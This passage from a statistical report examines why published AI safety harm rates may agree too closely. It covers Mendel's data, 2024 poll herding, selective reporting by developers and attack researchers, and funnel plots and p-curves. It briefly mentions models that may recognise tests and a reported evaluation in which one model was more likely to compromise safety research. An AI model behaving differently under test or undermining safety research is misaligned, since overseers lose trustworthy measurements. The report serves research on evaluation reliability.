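In a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that the paper has no data on police line-ups. Gelman suspects that the result depends heavily on assuming independence, and is disturbed by people's willingness to apply it to real situations. The error rates for individual witnesses do come from an experiment, but Gelman is right about the assumptions that matter most here, because nobody measured how often line-ups are biased or how witnesses behave when they are.

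One reader of the post points out that honest witnesses could all make the same mistake, even in a properly run line-up, because the suspect has some striking feature. In safety tests, a response that opens with an apology and then gives dangerous instructions might similarly mislead several well-designed judges. Gunn and colleagues say that if bias ranged continuously from slight to severe, the result would depend heavily on how common each degree of bias was. They modelled the fault as all-or-nothing because they lacked the data for anything more realistic.

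Gelman grants that the mathematics has some relevance to real problems. The argument establishes a limit on what repetition can prove. More tests make an unsafe model less likely to pass by luck, but they do not correct a fault that affects every test. The peak at five tests, however, is not a rule for safety evaluations.

Gunn and colleagues give a clearer example of this limit from cryptography. Many systems check whether a large number is prime by repeating a random test, and each repetition reduces the chance of a wrong answer to at most a quarter of what it was. After 64 repetitions the chance should be negligible. But a memory error could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of such an error at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month. That is far larger than the chance of a wrong answer after 64 repetitions, and more repetitions can't reduce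 it.

### Mendel's peas

The most famous results that seem too good to be true are those of Gregor Mendel, the monk who worked out the basic laws of heredity by breeding peas between 1856 and 1863. His theory predicts fixed ratios, such as 3 round peas to 1 wrinkled among the offspring of certain hybrids. *The Mendel-Fisher Controversy* (Franklin, 2008) gives Mendel's counts as 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

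In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher tested all of Mendel's results together. His test resembles the left-tail test for Q, but it measures distances from the predicted ratios instead of a pooled estimate. The total would average about 84 by chance, but it was only 41.6. Fisher put the probability of such a close fit at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments and got about 2 in 100,000. Mendel's total was half its chance average, while set A's Q was only 6% of its own. But a total as low as half its average is far less likely with 84 degrees of freedom than with five.

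Fisher also noticed that some of Mendel's results agreed with the wrong number. A pea plant with a dominant trait, such as a long stem, can be either pure-bred or a hybrid, and there should be two hybrids for every pure-bred plant. To tell them apart, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and classified it as pure-bred if all ten had the dominant trait. But a hybrid has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten such offspring, so this method misclassifies some hybrids as pure-bred. Among 600 plants, about 400 should have been hybrids, and Mendel's method should have found about 377 or 378 of them. He reported 399.

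Fisher calculated that luck would produce such a convenient deviation about once in 29 trials, so this is much weaker statistical evidence than the overall fit. But it is more informative about the cause, because it suggests that somebody's expectations influenced the results. The same check works for harm rates when a judge's error rates are known. Suppose careful human labelling finds a harm rate of 20%. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones should report about 26%, so a reported rate of 20% would need explaining.

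Fisher suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel. He also considered an innocent bias, in which whoever sorted the peas classified ambiguous seeds in the theory's favor. He thought this could not explain the experiments that classified whole plants.

Pires and Branco propose an explanation that involves no false data. In their model, Mendel repeated an experiment if it fitted the theory badly and reported only the better result. The model fits best if he repeated experiments whose fit was among the worst 20% that chance would produce. Under that rule, an overall fit as close as Mendel's would occur about a third of the time. Mendel did repeat one experiment, after getting 60 hybrids and 40 pure-bred plants where the theory predicted about 67 and 33. The second attempt gave 65 and 35. But he published both results, so this is evidence that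 he repeated experiments with poor results, not that he hid those results.

In *Mendel's pea crosses*, Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) argue that there is nothing to explain, because earlier analysts ignored four plants that Mendel had described as extreme cases. Including them brings the total to 86 or 91, depending on how one experiment is treated, compared with an expected 88. This is not convincing, since Mendel chose the four plants for being extreme and they alone contribute about 41 to the total. Ellis and colleagues also suggest that Mendel may have studied two traits in the same plants, so that not all the results were independent. That would make very low totals somewhat more common, but one such pair would make little difference among 84 comparisons.

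Unusual regularity in pea plants does not explain why Mendel's results fit the ratios more closely than chance allows. A review by Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, describes how the pea geneticist Weeden tested this explanation with other researchers' results going back to 1927 and found that they varied by normal amounts. Weeden also found that Mendel's results were closest to the theory for traits that can be hard to classify, which supports the idea of biased sorting. Weeden did not rule out falsification by an assistant.

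Mendel's laws are correct even if somebody adjusted or selected his data. Three botanists replicated the results around 1900, according to *Johann Gregor Mendel*, and geneticists have confirmed them many times since.

### The American polls of 2024

Polls before the 2024 US presidential election also agreed suspiciously well. In NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024), the political scientist Josh Clinton analysed 321 polls from the seven most contested states. Even if every state had been exactly tied, random sampling should have produced a lead of more than five points in about 32 of the polls, but only nine showed one. Another 69 polls, or 21%, showed an exact tie, about twice as many as expected.

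Clinton saw two possible causes. One was herding, in which pollsters adjust an odd-looking result toward other polls. Pollsters weight their samples, counting some people's answers more than others' to match the expected electorate. Reasonable choices of weights can move a result by up to eight points, which gives pollsters some room to herd. Clinton thought it more likely that many pollsters had started to weight in similar ways after underestimating Donald Trump's support in 2020.

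The expected number of 32 was also probably too high. It is based on simple random sampling, but many pollsters made sure their samples had the right proportions of each candidate's 2020 voters. Because most people vote for the same party again, this removes much of the chance variation. Fixing the number of attack prompts in a safety test has the same effect, and it halved the standard error in an earlier example.

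*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, an October 2025 report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), confirms that the polls had become more alike. In the contested states, the candidates' margins in the last two weeks of the campaign had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016.

To test for herding, the task force compared each poll with two averages of other polls, one from the seven days before its release and one from the seven days after. A pollster who copies others can copy only the earlier polls, so a herded result should be closer to the earlier ones. The task force found no such difference overall. Only one firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls, which could be chance when many firms are tested.

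This test works best when opinion is moving. If the average stays the same for weeks, a herded poll will be equally close to the earlier and later polls. The polls moved only slightly in 2024, so the test could have missed herding towards a stable consensus.

The task force also obtained the raw data from some polls and weighted them all the same way. In one group of samples, the standard deviation of the errors was 7.6 points without weights and 4.0 with common demographic weights, such as age and education. Adding people's 2020 votes to the weights left the standard deviation almost unchanged, at 4.1, but cut the average error from 5.5 to 3.4 points. Across the polls, the spread was generally similar with common weights and with the firms' own weights.

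AAPOR found no evidence of herding and concludes that the polls agreed because their methods had converged. The experiment shows that ordinary weighting can greatly reduce the spread. It is less clear that weighting explains why polls were closer in 2024 than in 2020, since demographic weighting was not new and adding past votes did not reduce the spread any further in these samples. But the samples covered different kinds of contests and came only from firms that shared their data, so they may not reflect what happened in the contested states.

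Compared with the election results, polls from the final two weeks had an average error of 3.3 points across all contests, down from 5.3 in 2020, so the polls had become more accurate as well as more alike. But they still overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of 2.7 points. Averaging more polls would not have removed that error, because most of them shared it. AAPOR warns that similar methods can amplify shared blind spots, and this can happen without any herding.

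### What can separate the explanations

The task force could investigate the polls because it had some of the raw data and could ask firms about their methods. Fisher had to reconstruct Mendel's experiments from a published paper, and people were still arguing about them more than 80 years later. Most readers of harm rates are in Fisher's position. They see a percentage and a description of the method, but not the responses or the cut-offs the evaluators tried and rejected.

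An analyst with the raw responses could adapt the weighting experiment by rescoring every evaluation with the same judge and cut-off. This would normally bring the rates closer together. If they move further apart, differences in the original scoring must have been offsetting other differences between the evaluations, either by coincidence or because the teams adjusted their cut-offs to match an expected result. Records of the cut-offs each team tried would help distinguish between these explanations.

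Results for smaller groups can provide further evidence. The 2024 polls agreed about the overall race but not about how particular groups would vote. Some had Kamala Harris leading by 25 points among Hispanic voters, while others had her behind, and estimates for young adults and independents varied by 15 to 20 points. AAPOR attributes this partly to small samples, but also to real differences in method. The variation shows that the pollsters had not copied one another's data. It doesn't rule out herding, because a pollster could have chosen weights that brought its overall result close to other polls' while its group results still differed from theirs.

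The equivalent for safety tests is the harm rate in each category, such as fraud, privacy or violence. If six evaluations agree on 20% overall and are also unusually close in every category, shared prompts or responses are a likely explanation. If the category rates vary normally and only the total is unusually stable, shared data is less likely, and it makes sense to check how the teams combined the categories and whether they adjusted anything after seeing the total.

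The polls and the pea experiments could also be checked independently, because officials counted the votes and other botanists grew more peas. Harm rates usually can't be checked this way, since there is no comparable count of how often a model causes harm in use. A developer could sample real conversations at random, but somebody would still have to decide which responses were harmful, and a judge with the same blind spots as the original judges would repeat their mistakes.

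A partial substitute is to include a model known to be unsafe, like the deliberately weakened ones in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison. If such a model fails a set of tests, those tests can't have a fault that makes every model pass. In the earlier calculation, ruling out that fault would raise the probability of safety after five passes from 92% to 99.6%. But this check would not rule out a fault that affects only the model being evaluated, such as that model's ability to recognise tests, and it can't show whether a measured harm rate of 20% should be 10% or 30%.

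## How selective reporting narrows the published range

Analysts can rescore responses and compare category rates only for published evaluations. If teams run twelve evaluations and publish only the six whose results they like, outsiders can't check the other six, and the published results may agree closely just because of how the teams chose them.

### Agreement from selection alone

Suppose many teams test a model with a true harm rate of 20%, each using 200 fresh test cases. Their results roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the teams publish only results above 20%, the published results have only 36% (1 − 2/π) of the original variance. Their standard deviation falls to 1.7 points, and their average is 22.3%, which is 2.3 points above the true rate.

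Now suppose a respected benchmark has already put the rate at 20%, and the teams publish only results within one standard deviation of it, between 17.2 and 22.8%. The variance falls to 29% of the original:

1 − 2φ(1) / (2Φ(1) − 1) = 1 − 0.484/0.683 = 0.29

Here φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation above its mean, and Φ(1) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The published results have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and still average 20%, so they show no visible bias even though the teams have discarded about a third of their results.

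For six published results, Q averages 1.8 under the first rule and 1.5 under the second, compared with 5 without selection. Agreement as close as set A's would occur in about one set in 24 under the first rule and one in 42 under the second, compared with one in 380 without selection. But under either rule, only about one set in ten would fall below the left-tail test's 0.01 threshold, so the test would usually miss the selection.

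Under the second rule, the average is right only because the accepted figure is right. If the true rate were 15% and teams still published only results between 17.2% and 22.8%, they would publish about a fifth of their results. These would average 18.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the published results would agree more closely than if the accepted figure were right.

Selection can also hide differences in method. The next table keeps the true average at 20% and the accepted range at 17.2 to 22.8%, and adds variation from method to the sampling error:

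| Standard deviation from method | Standard deviation of all results | Share published | Standard deviation of published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.8 points | 68% | 1.5 points |
| 5 points | 5.7 points | 38% | 1.6 points |
| 10 points | 10.4 points | 21% | 1.6 points |

The published results look about equally consistent in every row because the accepted range determines their spread. The share of results that teams throw away varies from row to row, but readers don't see it.

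The published range can narrow without any dishonesty. A team that gets a surprising rate will often suspect a bug and run the test again. Suppose every team reran any result more than one standard deviation from 20%, using fresh test cases, and reported the second result whatever it was. The variance would still fall to about 52% of its original value, because the first results kept by 68% of teams would have only 29% of the original variance, while the reruns would have all of it. Pires and Branco explain Mendel's data in a similar way. Checking surprising results is good practice, but unsurprising results can contain bugs too, and teams are less likely to look for them.

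### Choosing among versions of a model

The best-documented case of selection in AI testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that measures users' preferences rather than harm rates. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 243 models from 42 providers and found that a few companies could test several private variants of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

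The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if they all come from identical models. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is ordinary for scores this noisy, so a company could gain several places by submitting a model twice and keeping the better score. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

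The second gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality. Choosing the better version is not misleading if the company then releases it, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck is bias. It is hard to say how large that part is, even with the paper's simulation, because in one passage testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another testing 20 raises it by about 50.

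The private testing is well documented, but Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' final scores. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that companies published their best scores. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

Developers could do the same with harm rates, since they often have several candidate versions of a model near the end of training. If a developer tested ten versions with 200 cases each, and all ten had a true harm rate of 20%, the lowest result would average 15.6%. If many developers did this and reported only their lowest result, the reported rates would have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, so they would agree well but average more than four points too low.

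No audit seems to show how often evaluators report safety test results selectively. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting checklist, treats this as a risk and asks evaluators whether they ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and whether the version they tested differs from the released one.

Outsiders usually can't answer the second question for themselves. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their models. Seven published quantitative safety results and six compared results across versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in the safety report was the one customers were using. They searched specifically for counterexamples before reporting that there were none. The finding shows that outsiders could not tell if a company had swapped models, not that any company did.

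### Choosing the setting

Researchers who study attacks have the opposite temptation. Most attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often headline the success rate from the best setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how much the choice of setting can matter, using 100 harmful requests and several small open models. For one kind of attack on one model, the best of nine settings had a success rate of 69%, while the average was 39.7%. For another kind, the best of 36 settings reached 81%, while the average was about 16%.

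These averages exaggerate the effect of choosing a favourable setting. The nine settings included three levels of attacker effort. At the highest level the average was 59%, so about two thirds of the gap between 69% and 39.7% comes from averaging in weaker attacks. Of the 36 settings for the other attack, 15 never succeeded. An attacker would drop those immediately, which would raise the average.

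Reporting only the best setting can also make a model look safer than it is. Maple and colleagues found that at least one setting worked for 88% of requests with the first attack and 100% with the second. A headline rate of 69% therefore understates the success rate of an attacker who tries all the settings, even though it overstates the rate for a typical setting.

Reporting only the best setting can shrink or widen the differences between models. For the first attack, the best rates on two models were 69 and 75%, while their averages across all nine settings were 39.7 and 51.6%, so selection roughly halved the difference. For the second attack, the best rates on three models ranged from 17 to 81%, while their averages ranged from about 3 to 16%, so selection widened the range from about 13 to 64 percentage points. The variance reductions calculated above apply when teams select among results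 that differ only by chance, and they may not hold when some settings work better than others.

### Choosing prompts, judges and counting rules

There is less direct evidence about how researchers select prompts and judges, because they rarely report the ones they tried and rejected. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, checks whether authors describe their prompting strategy but does not track which judge model they chose.

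The earlier experiments show that choosing which result to report could have a large effect. Researchers who tried all twelve of Zhang's versions of a judge's instructions could nearly triple DeepSeek V3's reported harm rate by publishing the highest result instead of the lowest, while still describing the chosen instructions fully and accurately. The experiments don't show that anyone has selected a judge this way.

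The choice of counting rule is easier to see in published results. Of the ten models that *EvalSafetyGap* compared, seven had publicly reported attack success rates for a single attempt, but only two had rates across 100 attempts. One of those two was Claude Opus 4.5, whose figures correspond to about 5% for one attempt and 63% for 100. The missing 100-attempt rates are therefore likely to be much higher than the published single-attempt rates. But nobody outside the companies knows whether the developers of the other eight models measured those rates and left them out, or never measured them.

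The same doubt applies to the choice of tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the dangerous-capability tests that companies had disclosed. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, and DeepSeek reported none for R1. A blank entry can mean that the company got an unwelcome result, didn't run the test, or kept a good result private.

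### Opposed incentives

Researchers who look for failures and developers who want to release a model benefit from different results. *EvalSafetyGap* argues that this can bias published safety results in both directions. Successful new attacks make attractive papers, while failed attacks and negative replications tend to stay unpublished. Developers may emphasise the defences they evaluated and leave out attacks they never ran or results that are difficult to disclose. The survey concludes that neither kind of report is an unbiased census, but it does not measure the strength of either bias.

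When an analyst pools both kinds of report, the biases can cancel out. Suppose six teams test a model with a true rate of 20%. Three are research teams that publish only results above 20%, and three are developers that publish only results below it. The researchers' results average 22.3% and the developers' 17.7%, so the pooled rate is 20%. Q averages about 5.6, close to the 5 expected from chance, so neither the pooled rate nor the spread reveals that every team selected its results.

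Stronger selection makes the two groups look different. If each research team publishes the highest of ten results and each developer the lowest of ten, the groups average 24.4% and 15.6%. The pooled rate is still 20%, but Q averages about 16. Most analysts would read this as ordinary heterogeneity and widen their interval. Yet the three results within each group agree too closely, with an average Q of 0.7 instead of the expected 2. Analysts should therefore look at researchers' and developers' results separately, although three results per group are too few for the left-tail test to be much use.

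The pooled rate is right in these examples only because the two groups are the same size and select results equally strongly. If there were five research teams and one developer, the stronger kind of selection would give a pooled rate of 22.9%.

Researchers and developers also tend to measure different things. A researcher might find that an attack succeeds 35% of the time, while a developer finds harmful responses to 5% of ordinary requests. The average, 20%, is a plausible harm rate for a model, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves either under attack or in ordinary use.

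### What developers disclose and what they drop

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card or model card, a report that accompanies a new model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 of these and similar release reports, along with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven subjects including bias, sensitive content and privacy. A subject got 0 if a report didn't evaluate it and 3 if the evaluation was described in enough detail to understand it properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

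That comparison probably favors outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not whether its results are good or bad.

Changes over time are more relevant to selective reporting. Reuel and colleagues found that developers reported less on bias and environmental costs across successive releases. Meta, for example, reported its bias evaluations in detail for several early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. The decline was not steady across the industry. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. Sensitive content, the subject closest to most harm rates, was the most consistently reported of the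 seven subjects.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, which gives some direct evidence about motives. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. But interviewees also blamed a lack of good tests and of staff to run them. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are.

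System cards do include unfavourable results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card for these two Claude models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula, the card included a test by the UK's AI safety institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Simula objects that the card reported this and other declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, though Anthropic still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google did.

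A summary score can hide changes in what developers disclose. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared developers' disclosures about pretraining, the first stage of training, across 24 pairs of successive releases. In total, 28 items newly met its requirements and 38 no longer did. Two successive versions of the open model OLMo both scored 17 out of 24, although the later version had gained three items and lost three others. The audit did not cover safety results, but a safety report could likewise replace some of its tests while keeping the same number.

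Developers also revise their promises about testing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% by a more lenient standard. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were silent about 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

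An AI system did the first round of coding in Zhu's study, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The study shows that developers mention favourable changes to their promises more often than unfavourable ones, but Zhu excluded system cards, so it is only a guess that developers treat test results the same way.

These audits document missing, vague or altered information, but none compares published safety results with a complete set of unpublished ones. Without that comparison, no one can measure how far selection has shifted the rates.

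### Whether to publish, and who gets to test

Developers can also delay a report or publish none at all. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for its most powerful new models. The Future of Life Institute's July table includes test results for that model, so this seems to have been a delay. But anyone pooling results at the time of release would have had to leave the model out.

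Missing reports can be hard to notice. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post about what was then the strongest public model, reports that its writers took a long time to notice the missing evals and that, as far as they knew, nobody had remarked on them before.

Outside testing avoids some of these problems, but developers can influence it too. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. The following month, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what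 outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned that the findings might reveal trade secrets.

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, and neither report shows that a company suppressed a high harm rate. But if developers can decide who tests a model and what the testers may publish, outside results can be selected in the same way as the developers' own, which would make agreement between the two weaker evidence than it seems.

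## What funnel plots and p-curves can show about harm rates

Outsiders can't see unpublished results, but selection sometimes leaves traces in the published ones, and meta-analysts have several tools for finding them. Most of these tools were made for medical trials and psychology experiments, which compare two groups. They work poorly on a plain harm rate and are more useful for comparisons, such as a model's harm rate with and without a safeguard.

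### How a funnel plot works

A funnel plot has one point for each study. The horizontal axis shows the study's result and the vertical axis shows its standard error, with zero at the top so that the most precise studies are highest. Chance moves the results of small studies further from the truth than those of large ones, so the points should spread out towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. If there is no bias and every study has the same true effect, about 95% of the points should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the pooled estimate (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011, *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*).

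Selective publication can make the funnel lopsided. In the earlier example, teams published only results above the true harm rate of 20%, and the published tests with 200 cases averaged 22.3%. Published tests with 2,000 cases would average 20.7%, and those with 50 cases 24.5%. The funnel leans right at the bottom, and its lower left side is empty.

Egger's regression measures this lean by fitting a line that predicts each study's result from its standard error, giving precise studies more weight. In this example the published average is always 20% plus 0.8 standard errors, so the line has a slope of 0.8. At a standard error of zero, which only an infinitely large test would have, the line gives 20%, the true rate. Egger's test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep.

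Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing. It removes the most extreme results on the crowded side until the funnel is roughly symmetrical, and recalculates the centre. It then puts the removed results back, adds a mirror image of each on the other side, and pools everything again. The mirror images are invented, so the new estimate depends on the assumption that missing studies caused the asymmetry.

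In *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that over 60% of the meta-analyses used funnel plots and about 46% used Egger's test or a variant. Of the 725 that checked for publication bias, 31% concluded that they had found it. Wu and colleagues can't say whether the bias is rarer than people think or the tests often miss it.

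The tests miss a lot in small collections. Sterne and colleagues advise against using them with fewer than ten studies, and say the minimum may be much higher when the true effects vary. The composite safety scores described earlier each average five or six safety tests, which is too few. Judging the plot by eye isn't a good substitute. Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated how people do this and found many false alarms and many missed biases unless the number of studies was very large.

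A symmetrical funnel plot can also hide selection. If teams publish only results close to an accepted figure, they remove points from both sides equally, so Egger's line stays vertical on the plot and trim-and-fill adds nothing. Egger's test can't detect this selection because it measures the funnel's asymmetry, not its width. The only visible sign is that the points crowd around the centre. Without selection, about a third of the points should be more than one standard error from the centre, but in set A, the six evaluations with rates between 19 and 21%, none is even half a standard error away.

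### Why plain harm rates make misleading funnels

Egger's test assumes that a study's standard error doesn't depend on its result, but harm rates closer to zero have smaller standard errors. This relationship reverses if the analyst converts the rates to log-odds, as many do, because the standard error is then √(1/r + 1/(n − r)), where r is the number of harmful responses out of n.

Set B from earlier in the report, with rates from 10 to 30%, shows the effect. All its evaluations have 200 test cases:

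| Harm rate | Standard error of the rate | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 points | 0.24 |
| 15% | 2.5 points | 0.20 |
| 20% (two evaluations) | 2.8 points | 0.18 |
| 25% | 3.1 points | 0.16 |
| 30% | 3.2 points | 0.15 |

The six evaluations are the same size and none is missing, but Egger's test gives a small p-value with both plain rates and log-odds. With plain rates, the evaluations with the highest harm rates look the least precise. The p-value is about 0.0003, which would suggest that somebody had hidden small evaluations with low harm rates. With log-odds, the p-value is about 0.0004 and the asymmetry is reversed, which would suggest that somebody had hidden small evaluations with high harm rates. An analyst who follows the advice of Sterne and colleagues wouldn't run the test on six studies of equal size, but the same false signal can appear in larger collections.

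*In meta-analyses of proportion studies, funnel plots* (Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations in which funnel plots of log-odds against precision were asymmetrical when the true proportion was extreme, even though no studies were missing. The asymmetry disappeared when the vertical axis showed the number of participants instead. Published data on deaths after surgery to repair the main abdominal artery showed the same difference. Harm rates for recent models are often close to zero, so funnel plots of them should have the number of test cases on the vertical axis.

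A funnel plot helps only if the evaluations have different sizes. If they all have 200 cases, the points lie on a horizontal line and there is no funnel. If their sizes differ, their methods probably differ too. The vaginosis comparison had clinicians rate answers to 61 questions, while AILuminate uses 12,000 prompts and automatic judges. If small tests by skilled attackers find harm in 35% of cases and large automated tests find it in 10%, the funnel will be strongly asymmetric even if every team publishes all its results.

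Sterne and colleagues list several other causes of asymmetry, including poor methods in small studies and chance. They also show that asymmetry affects the choice of pooling model. Small trials of magnesium after a heart attack suggested that it saved lives, but a very large one found no benefit. A fixed-effect (common-rate) model gives the large trial 90% of the weight and shows no benefit. In a random-effects (varying-rate) model, the small trials dominate and magnesium looks helpful. A later trial again found no benefit. Similarly, a varying-rate model would pull a pooled harm rate towards the small tests by skilled attackers. Comparing the two models' estimates is an easy way to check for this.

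It is also unclear which side of the funnel should be empty. In a drug trial, a positive result is one that favours the drug, but a proportion has no such direction, and methodologists disagree about whether to use these tests on proportions. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities*, a review of how often health workers follow infection-control rules, cites advice to avoid the tests, to interpret them cautiously and to plot study size, but it uses Egger's test and reports missing studies (p = 0.001). With harm rates, attack researchers may prefer high results and developers low ones, so selection could empty either side, or thin out both and leave the funnel symmetrical.

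Selection models are an alternative that includes an explicit assumption about how a study's chance of publication depends on its result. *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias* calls for using them more routinely, and Wu and colleagues note that they may work better than funnel-based methods when true effects vary a lot. But the analyst still has to decide which harm rates teams would rather not publish.

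### Two reviews of whether AI persuades better than people

Two meta-analyses of AI persuasion show how these tools work on real comparisons. Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. A positive g means language models persuaded people better than the alternative did.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was almost zero (g = 0.02, 95% interval −0.048 to 0.093), but I-squared was 76%, so the results varied far more than chance would explain.

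Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.018, which indicates a lopsided funnel, but trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. They note that the funnel looks mostly symmetrical apart from one small study with a very positive result, in which the model tailored its arguments to each person. That explanation is sensible, and it shows how a study's size can be linked to its method. But publication bias is hard to rule out with so little data. Twelve estimates barely meet the minimum of ten, five of the studies supplied two estimates each, and the high heterogeneity makes both methods less reliable.

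For the second meta-analysis, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, gave a group of AI agents nearly the same question in July 2026. The automated system searched for studies, extracted the numbers and pooled them for about $1.50. The pooled g was 0.143, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.226, so language models were more persuasive. I-squared was 88.3% and Egger's p-value was 0.006.

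The paper explains part of the gap. The system's question allowed comparisons with any message not written by a language model, while Hölbling and colleagues required a human persuader. The system found only five of their seven studies and added three others. One came out after the earlier search ended, another was a preprint from a site the earlier review had not searched, and the third should have been excluded because it measured which messages people preferred.

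The two studies that the system missed had 9,145 participants, 52% of the first review's total. Hölbling and colleagues cite one of them as a case where a model did not outperform people, so leaving it out probably raised the average.

The system also seems to have counted some evidence more than once. Its list includes three experiments on support for policies such as a smoking ban, and what appear to be the same three experiments from an earlier version of the paper. It also takes six estimates from two experiments on vaccine messages, because each measured three outcomes. So 12 of its 20 estimates appear to come from only five experiments. Unless the model accounts for this, the interval will be too narrow.

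The two reviews didn't always get the same numbers from the same studies either. For the seven effect sizes that Taherinezhad and colleagues could match, the correlation was 0.69. In the automated review, models did better on politics (0.182) than on health (−0.018), but the first review's combined analysis found the reverse.

Taherinezhad and colleagues nevertheless describe the two pooled results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work on reanalysis. That tolerance is larger than either estimate. A review that found people more persuasive by 0.15 would also have counted as similar to the first one. The two intervals overlap only from 0.059 to 0.093, and readers would conclude from the first review that there is no clear difference and from the second that AI is more persuasive.

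The paper also counts the two significant Egger tests as agreement, but the reviews share five studies, so the second test largely repeats the first. Neither test shows whether the asymmetry in the funnel plots comes from missing studies or from real differences between small and large ones.

### How a p-curve works

*P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) proposed examining how statistically significant p-values, those below 0.05, are distributed, without comparing studies by size. The method excludes non-significant results because they often stay unpublished, which makes the ones that are published a poor sample, whereas significant results are all publishable, at least in principle.

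If a safeguard has no effect, a p-value below 0.05 occurs 5% of the time, one below 0.04 occurs 4% of the time, and so on. Each band of width 0.01 therefore contains the same share of p-values, and the p-curve is flat. If the safeguard works, very low p-values are more common than ones just under 0.05.

Suppose researchers test a safeguard with 200 fresh cases without it and 200 with it, and the harm rate without it is 20%. If the safeguard lowers the rate to 13%, about 47% of such tests will be significant. If it lowers the rate to 10%, about 80% will. These percentages are the tests' power. The table shows how 100 significant results would be distributed, with rounding:

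| p-value | No effect | From 20% to 13% | From 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 20 | 52 | 74 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Simonsohn and colleagues call a curve with mostly low p-values right-skewed and say it has "evidential value", meaning that selective reporting can't be the only explanation for the results. A left-skewed curve, with most p-values just under 0.05, suggests p-hacking (trying different analyses until one is significant), because people who do it tend to stop as soon as they get below 0.05.

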